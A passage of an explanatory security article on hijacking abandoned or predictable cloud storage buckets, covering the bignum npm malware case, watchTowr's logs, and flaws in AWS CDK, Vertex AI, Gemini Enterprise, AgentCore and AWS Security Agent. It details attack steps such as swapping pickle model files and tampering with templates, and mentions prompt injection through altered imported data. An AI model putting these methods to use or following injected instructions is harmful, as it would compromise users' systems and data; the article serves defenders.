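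Three of the four Sparkle clients in watchTowr's published log entries used versions 1.18.1, 1.19.1 and 1.24.0, which predate the Sparkle 1 fix in 1.27.3. OSV's *CVE-2025-0509* (2025), a public record of the flaw, appeared on the same day as watchTowr's article, which doesn't mention it. It is unclear whether exploiting the flaw would have worked against these apps, because the separate check of the Apple developer signature might have stopped the replacement.

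The fourth client gave its version only as 313, which looks like an early build number. Sparkle's *Security and Reliability* tells developers not to use any version without the fix in 1.13.1. Before that fix, someone who tampered with an appcast or release notes on an unencrypted connection could read local files or run code. If build 313 predates the fix, a new bucket owner might not have needed to deceive the user.

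Since Sparkle 2.9, developers can require signatures on the appcast and the release notes. The option is off by default, according to Sparkle's settings guide. If verification keeps failing for 20 days, Sparkle by default starts offering updates again, but without release notes. The option doesn't help old copies of an app that check for updates only in a deleted bucket.

### Programs that people download directly

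GitUp's old bucket had also held the program itself, in `GitUp.zip`. Homebrew installs each program from a short recipe that gives the download address and normally a SHA-256 hash of the file. Recipes are stored in Homebrew's own repository, so a new bucket owner could not have changed a hash there, and Homebrew would have rejected a different file. But GitUp's recipe contained the setting `no_check`, which makes Homebrew skip the comparison. The recipe probably used this setting because GitUp kept the same address for every stable release, so a fixed hash would have stopped matching at the next release.

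A malicious copy of GitUp would run with the rights of the user who opened it. Since GitUp manages source code, that user is likely to be a programmer whose computer has credentials for code repositories. An attacker could then steal an employer's source code, as happened to Panic. Houseparty's installer could also be downloaded directly from its bucket, but its users were ordinary consumers.

The Anaconda installer in watchTowr's logs was a shell script, a text file of commands. Install instructions for such scripts often include a command that sends the download straight to the shell, which runs it without leaving a saved file to check. The script runs with the user's rights, or as root if the user starts it that way. According to watchTowr, people who downloaded the old patch that CISA had recommended for energy network software had no way to verify it. The patch would have run on an operator's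 computer, probably with administrator rights since it was a software update.

A script embedded in a web page, such as echo-chamber-js, runs in the browser of everyone who opens the page. A malicious version could steal login cookies and impersonate visitors on that website. The browser normally confines the script to that site, so it has less control over each computer than an installed program.

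### Files that become part of other software

A `.pom` file lists components in the format of Maven, a build tool for Java. Gradle, a build tool common in Android development, reads the list and downloads those components. The new owner of `fabric-artifacts-private` could have changed the list or supplied a malicious component. Malicious code could then run under the build server's account, which may have access to passwords and signing keys. It could also end up in the finished app and run on users' devices. If the product is a library, other developers may build it into their own software.

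watchTowr describes this as immediate control of hundreds of build servers, but the million requests don't establish that. Gradle searches a project's repositories in order, so many requests may have been for components that Fabric never published and that the builds then found elsewhere. A new owner could still have answered those requests with malicious files. The attack would have worked if a build searched the deleted bucket before the correct source and accepted the file without checking it. Build tools can verify signatures on Maven files, but watchTowr thinks it very unlikely that these builds did.

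A hash can also fail to protect a build because it covers the wrong file. *Supply Chain Insecurity* (Schmidt, Gegenhuber and colleagues, 2026) examines CocoaPods, a tool that adds outside code to iPhone apps. After a build, CocoaPods records a hash of each component's description, but not of its code. If someone takes over the address where the code is stored, they can change the code and the hash will still match. CocoaPods does let component authors specify a hash of the code. Developers who have a local copy are also safe until they clear it. Schmidt and colleagues found that 162 apps, 1.76% of their dataset, used components that someone could take over through abandoned domains or GitHub addresses.

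In the BOSH case, a single download could affect many servers. watchTowr found a script on GitHub that fetches a Windows program, `bosh-gcscli`, from a deleted bucket and packs it into an archive called `agent.zip`. The script doesn't check the program's hash or signature. A malicious version might do nothing on the computer that builds the archive, since that computer only copies the program. According to watchTowr, the contents of `agent.zip` run on every virtual machine that BOSH manages, though a Windows program would presumably affect only the Windows machines. The agent probably has extensive permissions, since BOSH uses it to manage the machine.

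watchTowr also received a request for this program from curl, a common download tool, but couldn't show that it came from the script. The payment card network's servers had used curl to request a related Linux program, `bosh-init`. curl checks the server's certificate but not the publisher's signature. The servers could have verified the file after downloading it, and the logs wouldn't show this.

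Virtual machine images give an attacker even more control, because each contains a complete operating system. The attacker has root rights inside the image and can add user accounts or alter the login software before the machine first starts. Any machine built from the image inherits these changes. The host computer isn't automatically affected, but the attacker can collect passwords that people enter on the virtual machine and try them elsewhere. watchTowr logged many requests for BOSH images.

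### Templates and settings

A new bucket owner could do damage by replacing templates, settings or AI model files, even though these may look like harmless data. Some AI model files can run code when a program loads them. CloudFormation creates whatever a template describes, using the permissions of the user or automated role that submits it. According to watchTowr, a malicious template could create new roles, give outsiders access, read unrelated storage and remove log entries. People who set up network appliances often have broad permissions, so the damage could extend to a whole AWS account.

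AWS asks users to confirm that a template may create permissions, but a genuine appliance template may need to create some too, so the prompt wouldn't necessarily make a user suspicious. The VPN vendor's manual didn't tell customers to check the templates before submitting them. Since some requests came from the vendor's own employees, a malicious template could have given an attacker access to the vendor's cloud account as well as its customers' accounts.

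The VPN appliances apparently requested `baseconfig` without anyone present to notice a problem. This file sets an appliance's certificates, keys and network routes, and watchTowr considers control of it equivalent to full administrator access to the appliance. An attacker could connect to the company's internal network as if they were an employee, or change the DNS servers to send users to false websites. Some appliances also hold keys for inspecting encrypted traffic, and the attacker could use these to read that traffic. The damage could therefore reach everyone who connects through the appliance. The appliances might have rejected a file without a valid signature, but watchTowr doesn't report any such check.

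The cases compare as follows, roughly from the most protected to the least:

| File | Integrity check | Result if the bucket changes hands |
|---|---|---|
| apt packages | Signed list; key on the user's computer | New owner's packages fail, except on some old or badly configured computers |
| yum packages | Signature in each package, if the setting is on | New owner's packages fail; old signed ones may work on new installations |
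| Sparkle update | Developer's signature | Malware fails; versions before the 2024 fix may be vulnerable |
| Sparkle's `appcast.xml` | None by default | False release notes can send users to malware |
| Maven `.pom` files | Optional signature, probably unused | Malicious code can enter the build and the finished app |
| VPN configuration | Unknown | Control of the appliance, if it accepts the file |
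| `GitUp.zip` through Homebrew | Hash check off | Malware runs with the user's rights |
| Installer scripts | None in the usual instructions | Commands run with the user's rights or as root |
| Web page scripts | None in the published case | Code acts as the visitor on that site |
| Virtual machine images | None reported | Root control of each machine built from the image |
| CloudFormation templates | None reported | Changes up to the limit of the submitter's permissions |
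| BOSH program in `agent.zip` | None in the script | Malware reaches the virtual machines that BOSH manages |

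## The bignum hijack and the evidence of real attacks

In 2023, an attacker re-registered a deleted S3 bucket and used it to send malware to people who installed bignum, a JavaScript package for calculating with very large whole numbers. This appears to be the only publicly confirmed case of someone using a re-registered bucket to replace software that programs were still downloading. Criminals have taken over thousands of other abandoned cloud names, including S3 buckets, but mostly to host pages that promote gambling and other sites.

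### How the attack worked

The npm package bignum includes compiled code, which runs only on the kind of computer it was built for. Users therefore need either a prebuilt binary or the tools to compile one. GitLab's *GMS-2023-1685* (2023), which reproduces the maintainers' warning, explains that versions 0.12.2 to 0.13.0 could download a prebuilt binary during installation. A helper program called node-pre-gyp fetched the file from an S3 bucket.

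If the package couldn't download the binary from the bucket, it looked for it on the user's own computer, according to *Hijacking S3 Buckets*, an account of the attack by the security company Checkmarx. With node-pre-gyp, this usually means compiling the code there. Installation could therefore still succeed after the bucket disappeared, and users had little reason to notice or complain.

The attacker then re-registered the bucket name and stored a file under the expected object key. The download worked again, so the installer stopped using its local fallback, which protected users only when the file was missing.

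The replacement binary did the same work as the original, so programs that used bignum kept running normally. It also collected details about the user and the computer and sent them to the hijacked bucket in the user-agent header of a web request. A bucket's owner can record that header in the access log, so the attacker didn't need a separate server. Checkmarx published the hashes of two different malicious files, one for version 0.12.5 and one for 0.13.0.

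Checkmarx lists user IDs, passwords, environment variables and the computer's name among the stolen data. The claim about passwords is doubtful because the functions Checkmarx cites as evidence, `getpwd` and `getuid`, don't normally give a program the user's password. The environment variables may have been the more serious loss, since developers often store access keys for cloud services and code repositories in them.

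### When it happened and how many people it affected

Checkmarx does not say when the attacker re-registered the bucket's name. Its article, published on 15 June 2023 according to SC Media's *Attacker seizes abandoned S3 bucket to launch malicious payloads*, puts the deletion about six months earlier, around December 2022. The maintainers warned on 24 May 2023 that the attacker was already serving malware, so the re-registration must have happened within about five months of the deletion. Checkmarx writes that the attacker noticed the bucket's "sudden abandonment", which suggests a quick takeover, but it gives no evidence of the timing.

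It is also unclear why the bucket disappeared. The warning calls it "expired", but S3 buckets have no expiry date. The owner may have deleted it because few people still used the versions that needed it, or may have stopped paying for the account. Guy Nachshon, the Checkmarx engineer who investigated the attack, mentions unpaid bills as one cause of such takeovers in general.

Version 0.13.1 of bignum, which GitLab lists as the fix because it can't download prebuilt binaries, was probably released before the hijack rather than in response to it. Checkmarx says the version had been available for more than three years. If that is right, the current version had stopped using the bucket long before the bucket disappeared, and only old versions still pointed to it.

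Nobody appears to have published the number of victims. Checkmarx and the maintainers' warning don't give one, and neither do SC Media or The Hacker News, a security news site that also covered the attack in 2023. The attacker's access log would have been the best record. The number may have been small because the affected versions were mostly out of use, but watchTowr's logs show that old software can keep requesting files for a long time.

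A computer that already had the genuine binary was safe until someone reinstalled bignum. Build servers often reinstall every package for each build, so they were probably more exposed than developers' laptops. Checkmarx says the risk from this bucket has been dealt with, but doesn't explain how or say whether Amazon took the bucket away from the attacker.

### Why ordinary precautions failed

The attacker never changed the bignum package on npm, so scans of version 0.13.0 before and after the hijack would have found the same files, including the same bucket address. To detect the hijack, a scanner would have had to download the binary from that address and examine it, and even this might not have helped. When Checkmarx submitted the file to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, none of them detected malware. Nachshon found the hidden behaviour only by taking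 the compiled code apart by hand.

Developers often pin a package to one version so that a hacked new release can't reach them. This didn't help with bignum, because the attacker had changed what an old version downloaded. Pinning could even prolong the danger by keeping a project on 0.13.0 when 0.13.1 was safe. npm can record a hash of each package, but that hash doesn't cover a binary that the package's install script downloads.

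Many companies keep private copies of the packages they use so that their builds don't depend on npm. Checkmarx warns that these copies would continue to contact the hijacked bucket. Releasing 0.13.1 didn't change them, and removing the affected versions from npm wouldn't have either, so each company had to find and replace its own copies.

The May 2023 warning made this easier, because tools that check a project's packages against a list of known problems could now flag the affected versions. In SC Media's report, Nick Rago of Salt Security recommends keeping a full inventory of software components for this purpose. An inventory would have helped a company find bignum quickly after the warning, but it would have been less useful in the months before, unless it also listed the bucket and someone was checking who owned it.

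### Other packages with the same weakness

After examining bignum, Checkmarx did what it calls a quick search of open-source software for other references to abandoned buckets. Its article mentions "dozens" of vulnerable packages in one place and "numerous packages and repositories" in another, but doesn't give an exact count or name them. Checkmarx then re-registered all the abandoned buckets it had found in open-source packages and stored a notice in them, so that anyone requesting the old files would receive it.

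*Edge of Tomorrow* (2025), the abstract of a talk at the hacker conference DEF CON, describes a later and much larger project in which a security researcher claimed 5,155 abandoned S3 buckets. The cloud provider then took them down. Both ordinary software and malware had used these buckets. The speaker, Maksim Shudrak, also describes an attack that reaches about 28,000 computers in 158 countries within days, but stresses that it never happened. The abstract gives no source for those figures, which may reflect requests that the buckets received.

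The 5,155 buckets are about 34 times as many as watchTowr re-registered, but the total doesn't show that the problem grew between 2023 and 2025. Shudrak searched more widely than Checkmarx, and an abandoned bucket may have received no requests that mattered. Shudrak argues that attackers could automate such takeovers with data analysis and custom AI agents. A shortage of available names has evidently not limited attacks, since criminals could have registered any of these buckets before Shudrak did.

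### What criminals do with abandoned cloud names

Criminals had been re-registering abandoned cloud resources for years before the bignum hijack, which Checkmarx describes as the first observed attack of its kind. That description may be true of attacks on software packages. In *Cloudy with a Chance of Cyberattacks*, Frieß, Gattermayer and colleagues (2024) spent three years tracking web addresses hosted on 12 cloud platforms and belonging to governments, universities, large companies and popular websites. They tracked about 1.5 million addresses at the start, in January 2020, and 3.1 million by the end.

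The researchers looked for subdomain takeovers among these addresses by downloading each site's home page every week and, where necessary, its sitemap, which lists the site's other pages. They identified groups of unrelated sites that had changed in the same way, inspected the new content by hand, and turned its common features into signatures for finding more cases. More than 300 organisations confirmed hijacks after the researchers notified them.

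The paper's abstract reports 20,904 hijacks, but its description of the data lists 17,698 different web addresses. Some addresses may have been hijacked more than once, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. The 17,698 addresses are about 0.6% of those the researchers were monitoring by the end. Most of the monitored addresses presumably still had their rightful owners, so criminals must have taken a higher proportion of the abandoned ones.

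Frieß and colleagues list 2,227 hijacks of websites hosted in S3 buckets. Every hijack they found involved a resource whose name the customer could choose freely, as with a bucket. They found no case in which criminals had obtained an abandoned IP address. They conclude that attackers prefer names they can register cheaply and at the first attempt. The cost of IP addresses may no longer deter attackers, since Intruder's researchers obtained the US Treasury addresses in Cerrudo's report for only about $3 each.

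Most hijackers wanted visitors. About 75% of the page samples contained spam designed to influence search engines, much of it promoting Indonesian gambling sites. A page on a university's or well-known company's address ranks higher in search results than the same page on a new domain, and the gambling sites pay for each visitor or registration. This kind of abuse affected 31% of the Fortune 500, and more than a third of the hijacks lasted over 65 days.

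Frieß and colleagues found almost no malware when they scanned 58,353 home pages for links to programs. VirusTotal's scanners labelled only two of the 2,628 files the researchers retrieved as Trojans, meaning malware disguised as ordinary software. Most of the Android apps among the files were for gambling. The researchers also found 83 stolen login cookies for sale that were linked to three of the hijacked addresses.

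These results are good evidence about hijacked websites but much weaker for attacks like the one on bignum. The study didn't monitor bucket addresses written directly into install scripts. In the buckets it did monitor, it checked the home page and the sitemap, so it would probably have missed malware served only under an old installer's object key, with no page linking to it.

### Who looks for buckets

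The decoy experiments by Izhikevich and colleagues measured a different activity, searching for open buckets with contents worth taking. Visitors to their 112 decoys in 2022 came from 6,567 network addresses, and nearly all were anonymous. About two thirds of the visitors used three hosting networks, two with a reputation for fraud and one known for hiding its customers' identities. The first visitor listed the contents of a decoy within 40 minutes of its creation.

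Visitors mostly guessed names that belonged to particular organisations. Over six months, a decoy named after a company received visits from an average of 195 addresses, compared with 134 for universities and 100 for government bodies. A decoy with a random name received visits from about one address if the researchers kept the name secret, and about six if they leaked it in places such as GitHub, Pastebin and a web page.

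The leaked names are the closest match to stale references, because a stranger can find both by reading public text. The low number of visits suggests that few people were collecting bucket names this way in 2022. But the researchers posted the names in new and obscure places, such as a single tweet from a new account, whereas a deleted bucket's name may appear in a popular package or manual. The decoys also provide no evidence of what visitors would have done with an unregistered name, since all the buckets existed.

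More than 700 addresses tried to download files, and more than 100 uploaded files, most of them empty. Four of the uploaded files were malicious, including one designed to give an outsider control of a computer. Only two uploads contained a warning to the owner that the bucket was open to the public.

In a second experiment in October 2022, the researchers created 120 decoy buckets named after 60 large companies and put a document with login details for a server in each. Visitors from 182 addresses downloaded the document. Eight of them then tried to log in to the server, which the researchers also controlled, making more than 3,000 attempts in total. One came from the network of a company that sells security testing, so the eight may not all have been criminals. But they had all used a stranger's login details without permission, and some had tried all 1,000 possible endings of an incomplete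 password.

Companies that invite outsiders to report security flaws attracted about 60% more visiting addresses than companies that don't. Some of the scanning may therefore have come from people hoping for a reward. The only person who emailed the supposed owner about an open bucket asked for payment, then wrote three more times to insist on it.

### Cases from 2025 and 2026

Criminals were still re-registering S3 buckets in 2025. *Cloudy with a Chance of Hijacking Forgotten DNS Records Enable Scam Actor* (Portal and Burton, 2025) describes a group that the security company Infoblox calls Hazy Hawk. Since at least December 2023, the group has taken over abandoned cloud resources belonging to dozens of large organisations. Infoblox began investigating after the group gained control of a US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention web address in February 2025. Links on the hijacked addresses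 send visitors through a series of advertising networks to fake virus warnings, fraudulent apps and other scams.

In March 2025, Hazy Hawk hijacked an S3 bucket called `oercommons` and distributed scam links to it. The links had the bucket's name in the path instead of at the front of the host name, so security filters that block a bucket by its host name would have missed them. Portal and Burton don't report that any software was still requesting files from `oercommons`. The case confirms that criminals re-register buckets, but the visitors Portal and Burton describe came through the group's links, not through stale references.

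No public report from 2025 or 2026 appears to describe an attacker distributing software through a re-registered bucket, as happened with bignum. Such attacks may be rare because search spam and scams bring in money more easily. They may also be hard to detect, since the victim's software keeps working and the download comes from the expected address. The bignum binary got past antivirus programs, and nobody has explained how the maintainers learned of it. There may have been other attacks, so the one known case can't be used to estimate how often they happen.

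Software can also keep requesting files from expired domain names. The Hacker News' *An Abandoned CDN Domain Was Re-Registered. Thousands of Sites Still Call It* (2026) describes a domain that once belonged to a content delivery network, a service that supplies files to other websites. A new owner registered it in July 2025, and thousands of websites, code repositories and manuals still refer to addresses under it. Its main page now offers a media downloader surrounded by advertisements. The article doesn't report that the new owner has sent malicious scripts to websites that still request files from the domain.

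The same article describes a confirmed attack in June 2024 involving polyfill.io, a domain that supplied a script to more than 110,000 websites. After the domain changed hands, it began redirecting some mobile visitors to other sites. Tools that examine a company's own code missed this, just as package scanners missed the bignum malware, because the harmful part arrived later from somewhere else. A server like polyfill.io's can also send a clean file to a scanner and a malicious one to a customer, whereas an S3 bucket normally returns the same stored file to everyone who requests a given key.

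*Zombies in Alternate Realities* (2026) looks for similar takeovers in Maven Central, the main public collection of Java packages. Publishers group their packages under names based on internet domains they own. The study found 290 groups that had published new versions after their publisher lost the domain, which someone had since re-registered. Of these groups, 214 continued to publish new versions after the re-registration. The study hasn't confirmed any of these versions as attacks, and some may come from the original developers, who could still have their publishing accounts. Confirming an attack would require comparing the contents and signing keys of versions from before and after the domain changed hands.

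## Cloud and AI tools that did not check who owned a bucket

Between 2024 and 2026, security researchers found several Amazon and Google tools that would use a stranger's bucket as if it belonged to the customer. Each tool built a bucket name from facts outsiders could learn, such as an account number and a region, and then used whatever bucket had that name. In most cases a stranger could claim the name before the customer first needed it, but with AWS's deployment tool CDK, a stranger could claim it after the customer deleted the bucket.

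The bignum hijack depended on a bucket name written into a package, but these tools calculate the name on each run. Anyone who knows the pattern can calculate it too, even if the name has never been public.

*Kicking the Bucket*, Amiad's account of three such flaws for the company Focal Security, explains the fault with an imaginary program that saves log files. The program uploads them to a bucket whose name contains the current year and month, first creating the bucket if it doesn't exist. Someone who notices the pattern in February can create the March bucket, and the program will send its logs there when March comes.

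Developers probably write such checks for convenience. A tool has to create its bucket on the first run, and it shouldn't fail on later runs just because the bucket already exists. The storage service correctly reports that the bucket exists, but the tool doesn't check who owns it. AWS's own code-checking rules flag this omission because a program could use the wrong bucket by accident.

A tool that does not check who owns a bucket may accept a re-registered bucket just as it would a squatted one. CDK was an exception because its setup command happened to block squatting.

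### CDK and the deleted staging bucket

AWS's Cloud Development Kit (CDK) lets developers describe servers, databases and permissions in an ordinary programming language. CDK turns the description into CloudFormation templates, which AWS uses to create these resources. Before the first deployment in an account and region, the developer runs `bootstrap`, a setup command that creates several roles (sets of permissions that a program can take on) and a staging bucket, where CDK briefly stores templates before CloudFormation reads them.

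The bucket's name consists of some fixed words, a nine-character qualifier, the account number and the region. The qualifier is the same for every customer who doesn't choose their own. A stranger who knows a customer's account number can therefore work out the likely bucket name for every region, as Aqua Security's *AWS CDK Risk* explained in 2024.

Claiming the name before first use did little harm. The `bootstrap` command tries to create the bucket, gets an error because the name is taken, and stops. The customer can then start again with a different qualifier. Claiming the name after a deletion was much more serious. If a customer had run `bootstrap` and later deleted only the bucket, the roles remained, and CDK continued as if the setup were complete. Aqua Security explains that customers might delete buckets to make room, because an AWS account could hold only 100 by default at the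 time.

In Aqua Security's attack, the stranger re-registers the deleted bucket's name and sets up a small program that runs whenever a file arrives in the bucket. When the customer next deploys with CDK, it uploads a template to the bucket, and the stranger's program adds an administrator role that the stranger can use. CloudFormation reads the altered template and can create the role because CDK gives CloudFormation administrator rights by default. The stranger then controls the customer's account. Aqua Security created the administrator role in a target account, while watchTowr only described what a malicious template could do.

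The researchers also estimated how many customers were exposed. They checked 38,560 accounts with well-known account numbers for traces of a default CDK setup in three popular regions, and found them in 782 accounts (2%). In 81 of those (about 10%), the roles existed but the staging bucket was missing. Some accounts lacked the bucket in more than one region, so the researchers counted over 100 bucket names that a stranger could have claimed.

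AWS told Aqua Security that about 1% of CDK users were affected. At that rate, the researchers should have found about eight vulnerable accounts among the 782 rather than 81, and chance can't explain a difference that large. Measuring against the whole sample of 38,560 doesn't give 1% either, since 81 is only 0.2% of it. AWS and Aqua Security must have been counting different groups.

The two figures probably count different people as users. Aqua Security's includes any account with leftover roles, even if its owner had deleted the bucket because they had stopped using CDK. AWS may have counted only customers who still deployed with it. AWS could also see users with a custom qualifier, whom the researchers' search would have missed. Accounts with well-known numbers may also be older than average, with more time to collect half-deleted setups. The search covered only three regions, but that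 would have made the researchers' figure too low, if anything. AWS hasn't published its method, so these explanations are guesses. The 10% is the share of a particular sample in which the bucket name was free. The attack also needed the customer to deploy again, and the proportion who would have done so may have been closer to AWS's 1%.

AWS fixed the flaw in CDK version 2.149.0. From that version, `bootstrap` adds a condition that limits the role CDK uses for uploads to buckets in the customer's own account. Uploads to a bucket that someone else has re-registered then fail.

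Installing the new version isn't enough for existing customers, because the role in their account keeps its old permissions. Anyone who ran `bootstrap` with version 2.148.1 or earlier has to upgrade and run it again, or add the condition by hand. AWS learned of the problem on 27 June 2024 and completed its own work on 9 August, but it didn't notify affected customers until 15 October. It added a warning to the command-line tool the next day.

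Aqua Security examined CDK after earlier research on predictable bucket names. *Bucket Monopoly Attack on AWS Services* (2024) lists six services in which the company had found similar flaws, including CloudFormation and SageMaker, AWS's platform for building AI models. The flaws let an attacker insert code or steal data by registering a bucket under a predictable name. AWS has fixed all six services, but Google's equivalent of SageMaker had the same weakness until 2026.

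### Model files that run code

Developers often use Google's Vertex AI platform through a Python package, `google-cloud-aiplatform`. If they didn't specify a staging bucket, the package built a name from the project's ID and the region. This default led to two separate flaws. In both, researchers described a stranger claiming the name before the customer's first use.

The flaws were dangerous because many AI models are stored in pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects and loading them later. A pickle file can contain instructions for rebuilding the object, and Python carries them out as it loads the file, so whoever writes the file can make the computer run any code they like. The code runs before the program can check what kind of object it has received. Python's documentation warns users to "never unpickle data that could have come from an untrusted source". The same risk applies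 to joblib, a set of Python tools that relies on pickle and that many developers use to save models.

Developers have no obvious reason to distrust a model they load from their own staging bucket. The first flaw, which Amiad found, affected Vertex AI Experiments, a feature for comparing how a model performs with different settings. A stranger who held the default bucket could alter a saved experiment so that the stranger's code would run with an engineer's access when the engineer loaded it in a notebook or on their own computer.

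This flaw is listed as CVE-2026-2473 in the public catalogue of security flaws. NVD's *CVE-2026-2473 Detail* (2026), a US government record, lists versions from 1.21.0 up to, but not including, 1.133.0 as affected. Google rated the flaw's severity at 7.7 out of 10. According to Google Cloud's *Changelog*, version 1.133.0, released on 8 January 2026, began requiring anyone saving a model to an experiment to specify a location or a staging bucket.

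Google says in Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* that customers don't need to do anything about CVE-2026-2473, but the fix is in a package that customers install themselves. On the same day, Google told them to update that package because of a different flaw. Google may also have changed something on its own servers, but the bulletin doesn't describe such a change, so updating is safer.

### A model swapped in about a second and a half

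The January fix covered only Experiments. When a developer uploaded a model for other uses, the package still fell back on the predictable bucket name and didn't check the owner. Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle*, published in June 2026, describes how a stranger could have used this to run code inside Google's infrastructure. Unit 42 had reported the flaw to Google on 5 March, after testing versions 1.139.0 and 1.140.0. The flaw is separate from CVE-2026-2473 and had no CVE number when The Hacker News covered it.

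In a normal upload, the package copies the model to the staging bucket. A Google service account acting for Vertex AI then reads the file and adds the model to a registry. When the customer deploys the model, Google loads it in a container, an isolated environment on Google's servers.

The attack worked only if the customer had no default staging bucket in that region and hadn't named another one. The attacker needed a Google Cloud project and the customer's project ID, which is often public. They created a bucket with the expected name and opened it to all authenticated Google Cloud users, so that both the customer's package and Google's service account could use it. As in the CDK attack, they also set up a program to run whenever a file arrived.

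The stranger had to act quickly, because the swap had to happen before Google's service account read the file. Unit 42 measured one attack as follows:

| Time after upload | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 ms | The customer's package uploads a model of 601 bytes |
| 804 ms | The stranger's program detects it |
| 1,433 ms | The program replaces it with a malicious file of 2,945 bytes |
| 2,460 ms | Google's service account reads the malicious file |

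The replacement was ready about a second before Google read it. A person couldn't reliably make the swap by hand, but a program that starts automatically and has the malicious file prepared can. The test model was tiny. The timing might differ for a model of several gigabytes, and Unit 42 doesn't report testing one.

The customer saw a successful upload and could deploy the model with the usual commands. When Google's container loaded the file, the malicious code ran and sent the container's temporary access token to the researchers. The token let them read files from other models deployed in the same Google-managed project, including a complete model with its trained weights. They could also read internal logs and list the customer's datasets and tables in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service. Unit 42 doesn't report reading another customer's models.

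An integrity check could have exposed the swap. If the package had sent Vertex AI a hash of the original model by a separate route, Vertex AI could have compared it with the file in the bucket. The stranger would still have received a copy of the model, which may be valuable, so the customer also needed an ownership check.

Google fixed the flaw in two steps. Version 1.144.0, released on 31 March 2026, added a random suffix to the default bucket name so that a stranger could no longer predict it. Version 1.148.0, released on 15 April, added an ownership check to model uploads, which also covers cases where a stranger learns the name in some other way. Unit 42 demonstrated the attack only on a name that the customer had never used. But if a customer had deleted the default bucket and a stranger had re-registered its name, the old code would apparently have calculated the same name and accepted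 the stranger's bucket.

In version 1.140.0, one of the two that Unit 42 successfully attacked, Google had also added warnings about loading pickle files. Those warnings presumably didn't help because the loading happened in Google's container, not on the developer's computer.

Unit 42 lists as affected only the two versions it tested, but versions 1.141.0 to 1.143.0 came out before the first fix, so they were probably vulnerable too. An old copy can easily remain in a notebook or an automated training job, and The Hacker News advises checking those as well as production systems. Unit 42 saw no sign that criminals had used the flaw.

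In September 2025, Amir and Mulugeta of Google's security staff advised customers to avoid predictable bucket names, but Google's own package kept generating them for another six months. Large companies evidently struggle to apply such advice to all the code they publish. The mistakes may be getting easier to find. Unit 42 used a language model, as attackers also can, to search the package for cloud resources whose names depended on project details, and says this greatly shortened work that once took days.

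### Imported data and shared folders

The other two flaws Amiad described affected Google products that used buckets for ordinary data. In both cases, the stranger had to claim the bucket's name before the customer's first use.

Gemini Enterprise, formerly called Agentspace, is Google's AI service for answering questions and automating work with a company's own data. When a company imported data from certain sources, the service placed it in a staging bucket whose name depended on the project number, the location and the type of source. A stranger who owned the bucket with that name could read the data and change it before Gemini Enterprise took it in. NVD's *CVE-2026-1727 Detail* adds that the service also used predictable bucket names for error logs.

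A changed record could make the AI give a false answer. It could also contain a prompt injection, which is text written so that an AI model treats it as an instruction. Amiad presents both as possible results of the flaw but doesn't report testing how the model would respond. The theft of imported data is more certain because it doesn't depend on the model's behaviour.

The third product, Cloud Run, runs customers' applications on Google's servers. It can connect a folder in an application to a bucket, so that files written to the folder also appear in the bucket. If the customer asked for such a folder without choosing a bucket, Cloud Run used a default name, which could be worked out from the application's public web address. A stranger who owned the bucket with that name could read and change the files in the folder while the application was running. The stranger did not have to act quickly,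 unlike with the Vertex AI upload, because the application kept using the bucket.

According to Amiad, Google fixed all three flaws before anyone exploited them.

### Code inside an agent

In March 2026, AWS disclosed a similar flaw in the AgentCore Starter Toolkit, which helps developers build agents and deploy them to Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's service for running customers' agents. An agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions with tools.

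According to AWS's *CVE-2026-4269* (2026), the toolkit didn't verify who owned an S3 bucket, so an outsider could have inserted code while the developer was building the agent. The code would then have run in AgentCore Runtime, where the finished agent operates.

Running code in an agent's runtime gives an attacker more direct control than changing the agent's data. A prompt injection works only if the AI model follows it, but code in the runtime runs regardless of the model's output. That code could probably also use any permissions and passwords available to the agent there. Reading the developer's instructions to the model might not reveal the problem, because they could be unchanged.

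AWS doesn't explain how the toolkit named its bucket, what file an outsider could replace, or whether anyone had demonstrated the whole attack. MITRE's *Improper S3 ownership verification in Bedrock AgentCore Starter Toolkit* (2026), the flaw's entry in the CVE catalogue, classifies it as a combination of predictable identifiers and unverified ownership, so a stranger could probably have claimed the bucket before its first use. AWS doesn't mention deleted buckets, and it's unclear whether re-registering one would also have worked.

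The flaw affected versions before 0.1.13, but only for users who built the toolkit after 24 September 2025. AWS doesn't explain the date, though a change to the toolkit may have introduced the fault then. Customers had to upgrade to 0.1.13 or later. The bulletin has no guidance on checking agents they had already built, which would matter if an outsider had inserted code before the upgrade. It doesn't report any attacks.

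### A security tool that could send source code to strangers

An attacker who controls a bucket can do serious damage even if victims never download a file from it. AWS Security Agent uses AI to review code for weaknesses and to test systems by trying to break into them. For a code review, the customer's software uploads an archive of the files to a bucket. In September 2026, AWS disclosed that two programs for using the service could upload the archive to a stranger's bucket.

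AWS's *CVE-2026-87912 and CVE-2026-87913* (2026) describes two flaws, the first in a plugin and the second in an MCP server, a program through which an AI agent can use outside tools. Both programs calculated the bucket name from the customer's account number and region but didn't check who owned the bucket. A stranger could claim the name before the customer's first scan and then receive the archive.

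The archive contained the customer's private source code and could include credentials and records of the customer's cloud infrastructure. A thief could use the credentials to enter other systems and search the code for weaknesses. Signatures and hashes wouldn't have prevented the theft, because they protect whoever receives a file, and this harm occurred as soon as the customer sent the archive.

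AWS fixed the plugin in version 1.1.0 and the MCP server in version 0.2.0. It warns that upgrading doesn't free a bucket name that a stranger has already taken, so customers should check that they own the bucket. Those who haven't used the service yet can create the bucket in advance, because they can't simply take the name back once a stranger has it.

Aqua Security advised AWS customers in 2024 to keep their account numbers secret. In the 2026 bulletin, AWS calls the account number "publicly known". A tool whose safety depends on keeping the number secret is badly designed, especially when the provider treats it as public, though secrecy may slow a casual attacker.

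OffSeq's *CVE-2026-87913* (2026), a commercial threat-tracking page, gives the MCP server flaw a medium severity score of 5.9 out of 10. The potential loss of confidential data is high, but the attack is complex and works only if the customer runs a scan. OffSeq had found no evidence of exploitation by 25 October 2026, but cautions that this doesn't prove the flaw is safe. A customer whose archive went to a stranger's bucket might have received no error message, and the stranger would have the access log.

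### Logs and copies that follow the name

Security Agent sends an archive when someone starts a scan. Other cloud services send files or messages to a bucket continuously, often unmonitored for years. In one of several tests of such data streams, Unit 42 showed that S3 replication would copy files to a bucket in an outside account that had taken a deleted bucket's name.

The researchers made the same switch with three Google services. Cloud Logging uses a rule called a sink to send an organisation's logs to a bucket. After the researchers deleted the bucket and recreated it in an outside project, the logs arrived there. They repeated the switch with Pub/Sub, which passes messages between programs. The first message reached the original bucket, and a message sent after the switch went to the new one. Storage Transfer Service copies files on a schedule. After the switch, the researchers added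 a file to the source, and it appeared in the outside bucket at the next scheduled transfer.
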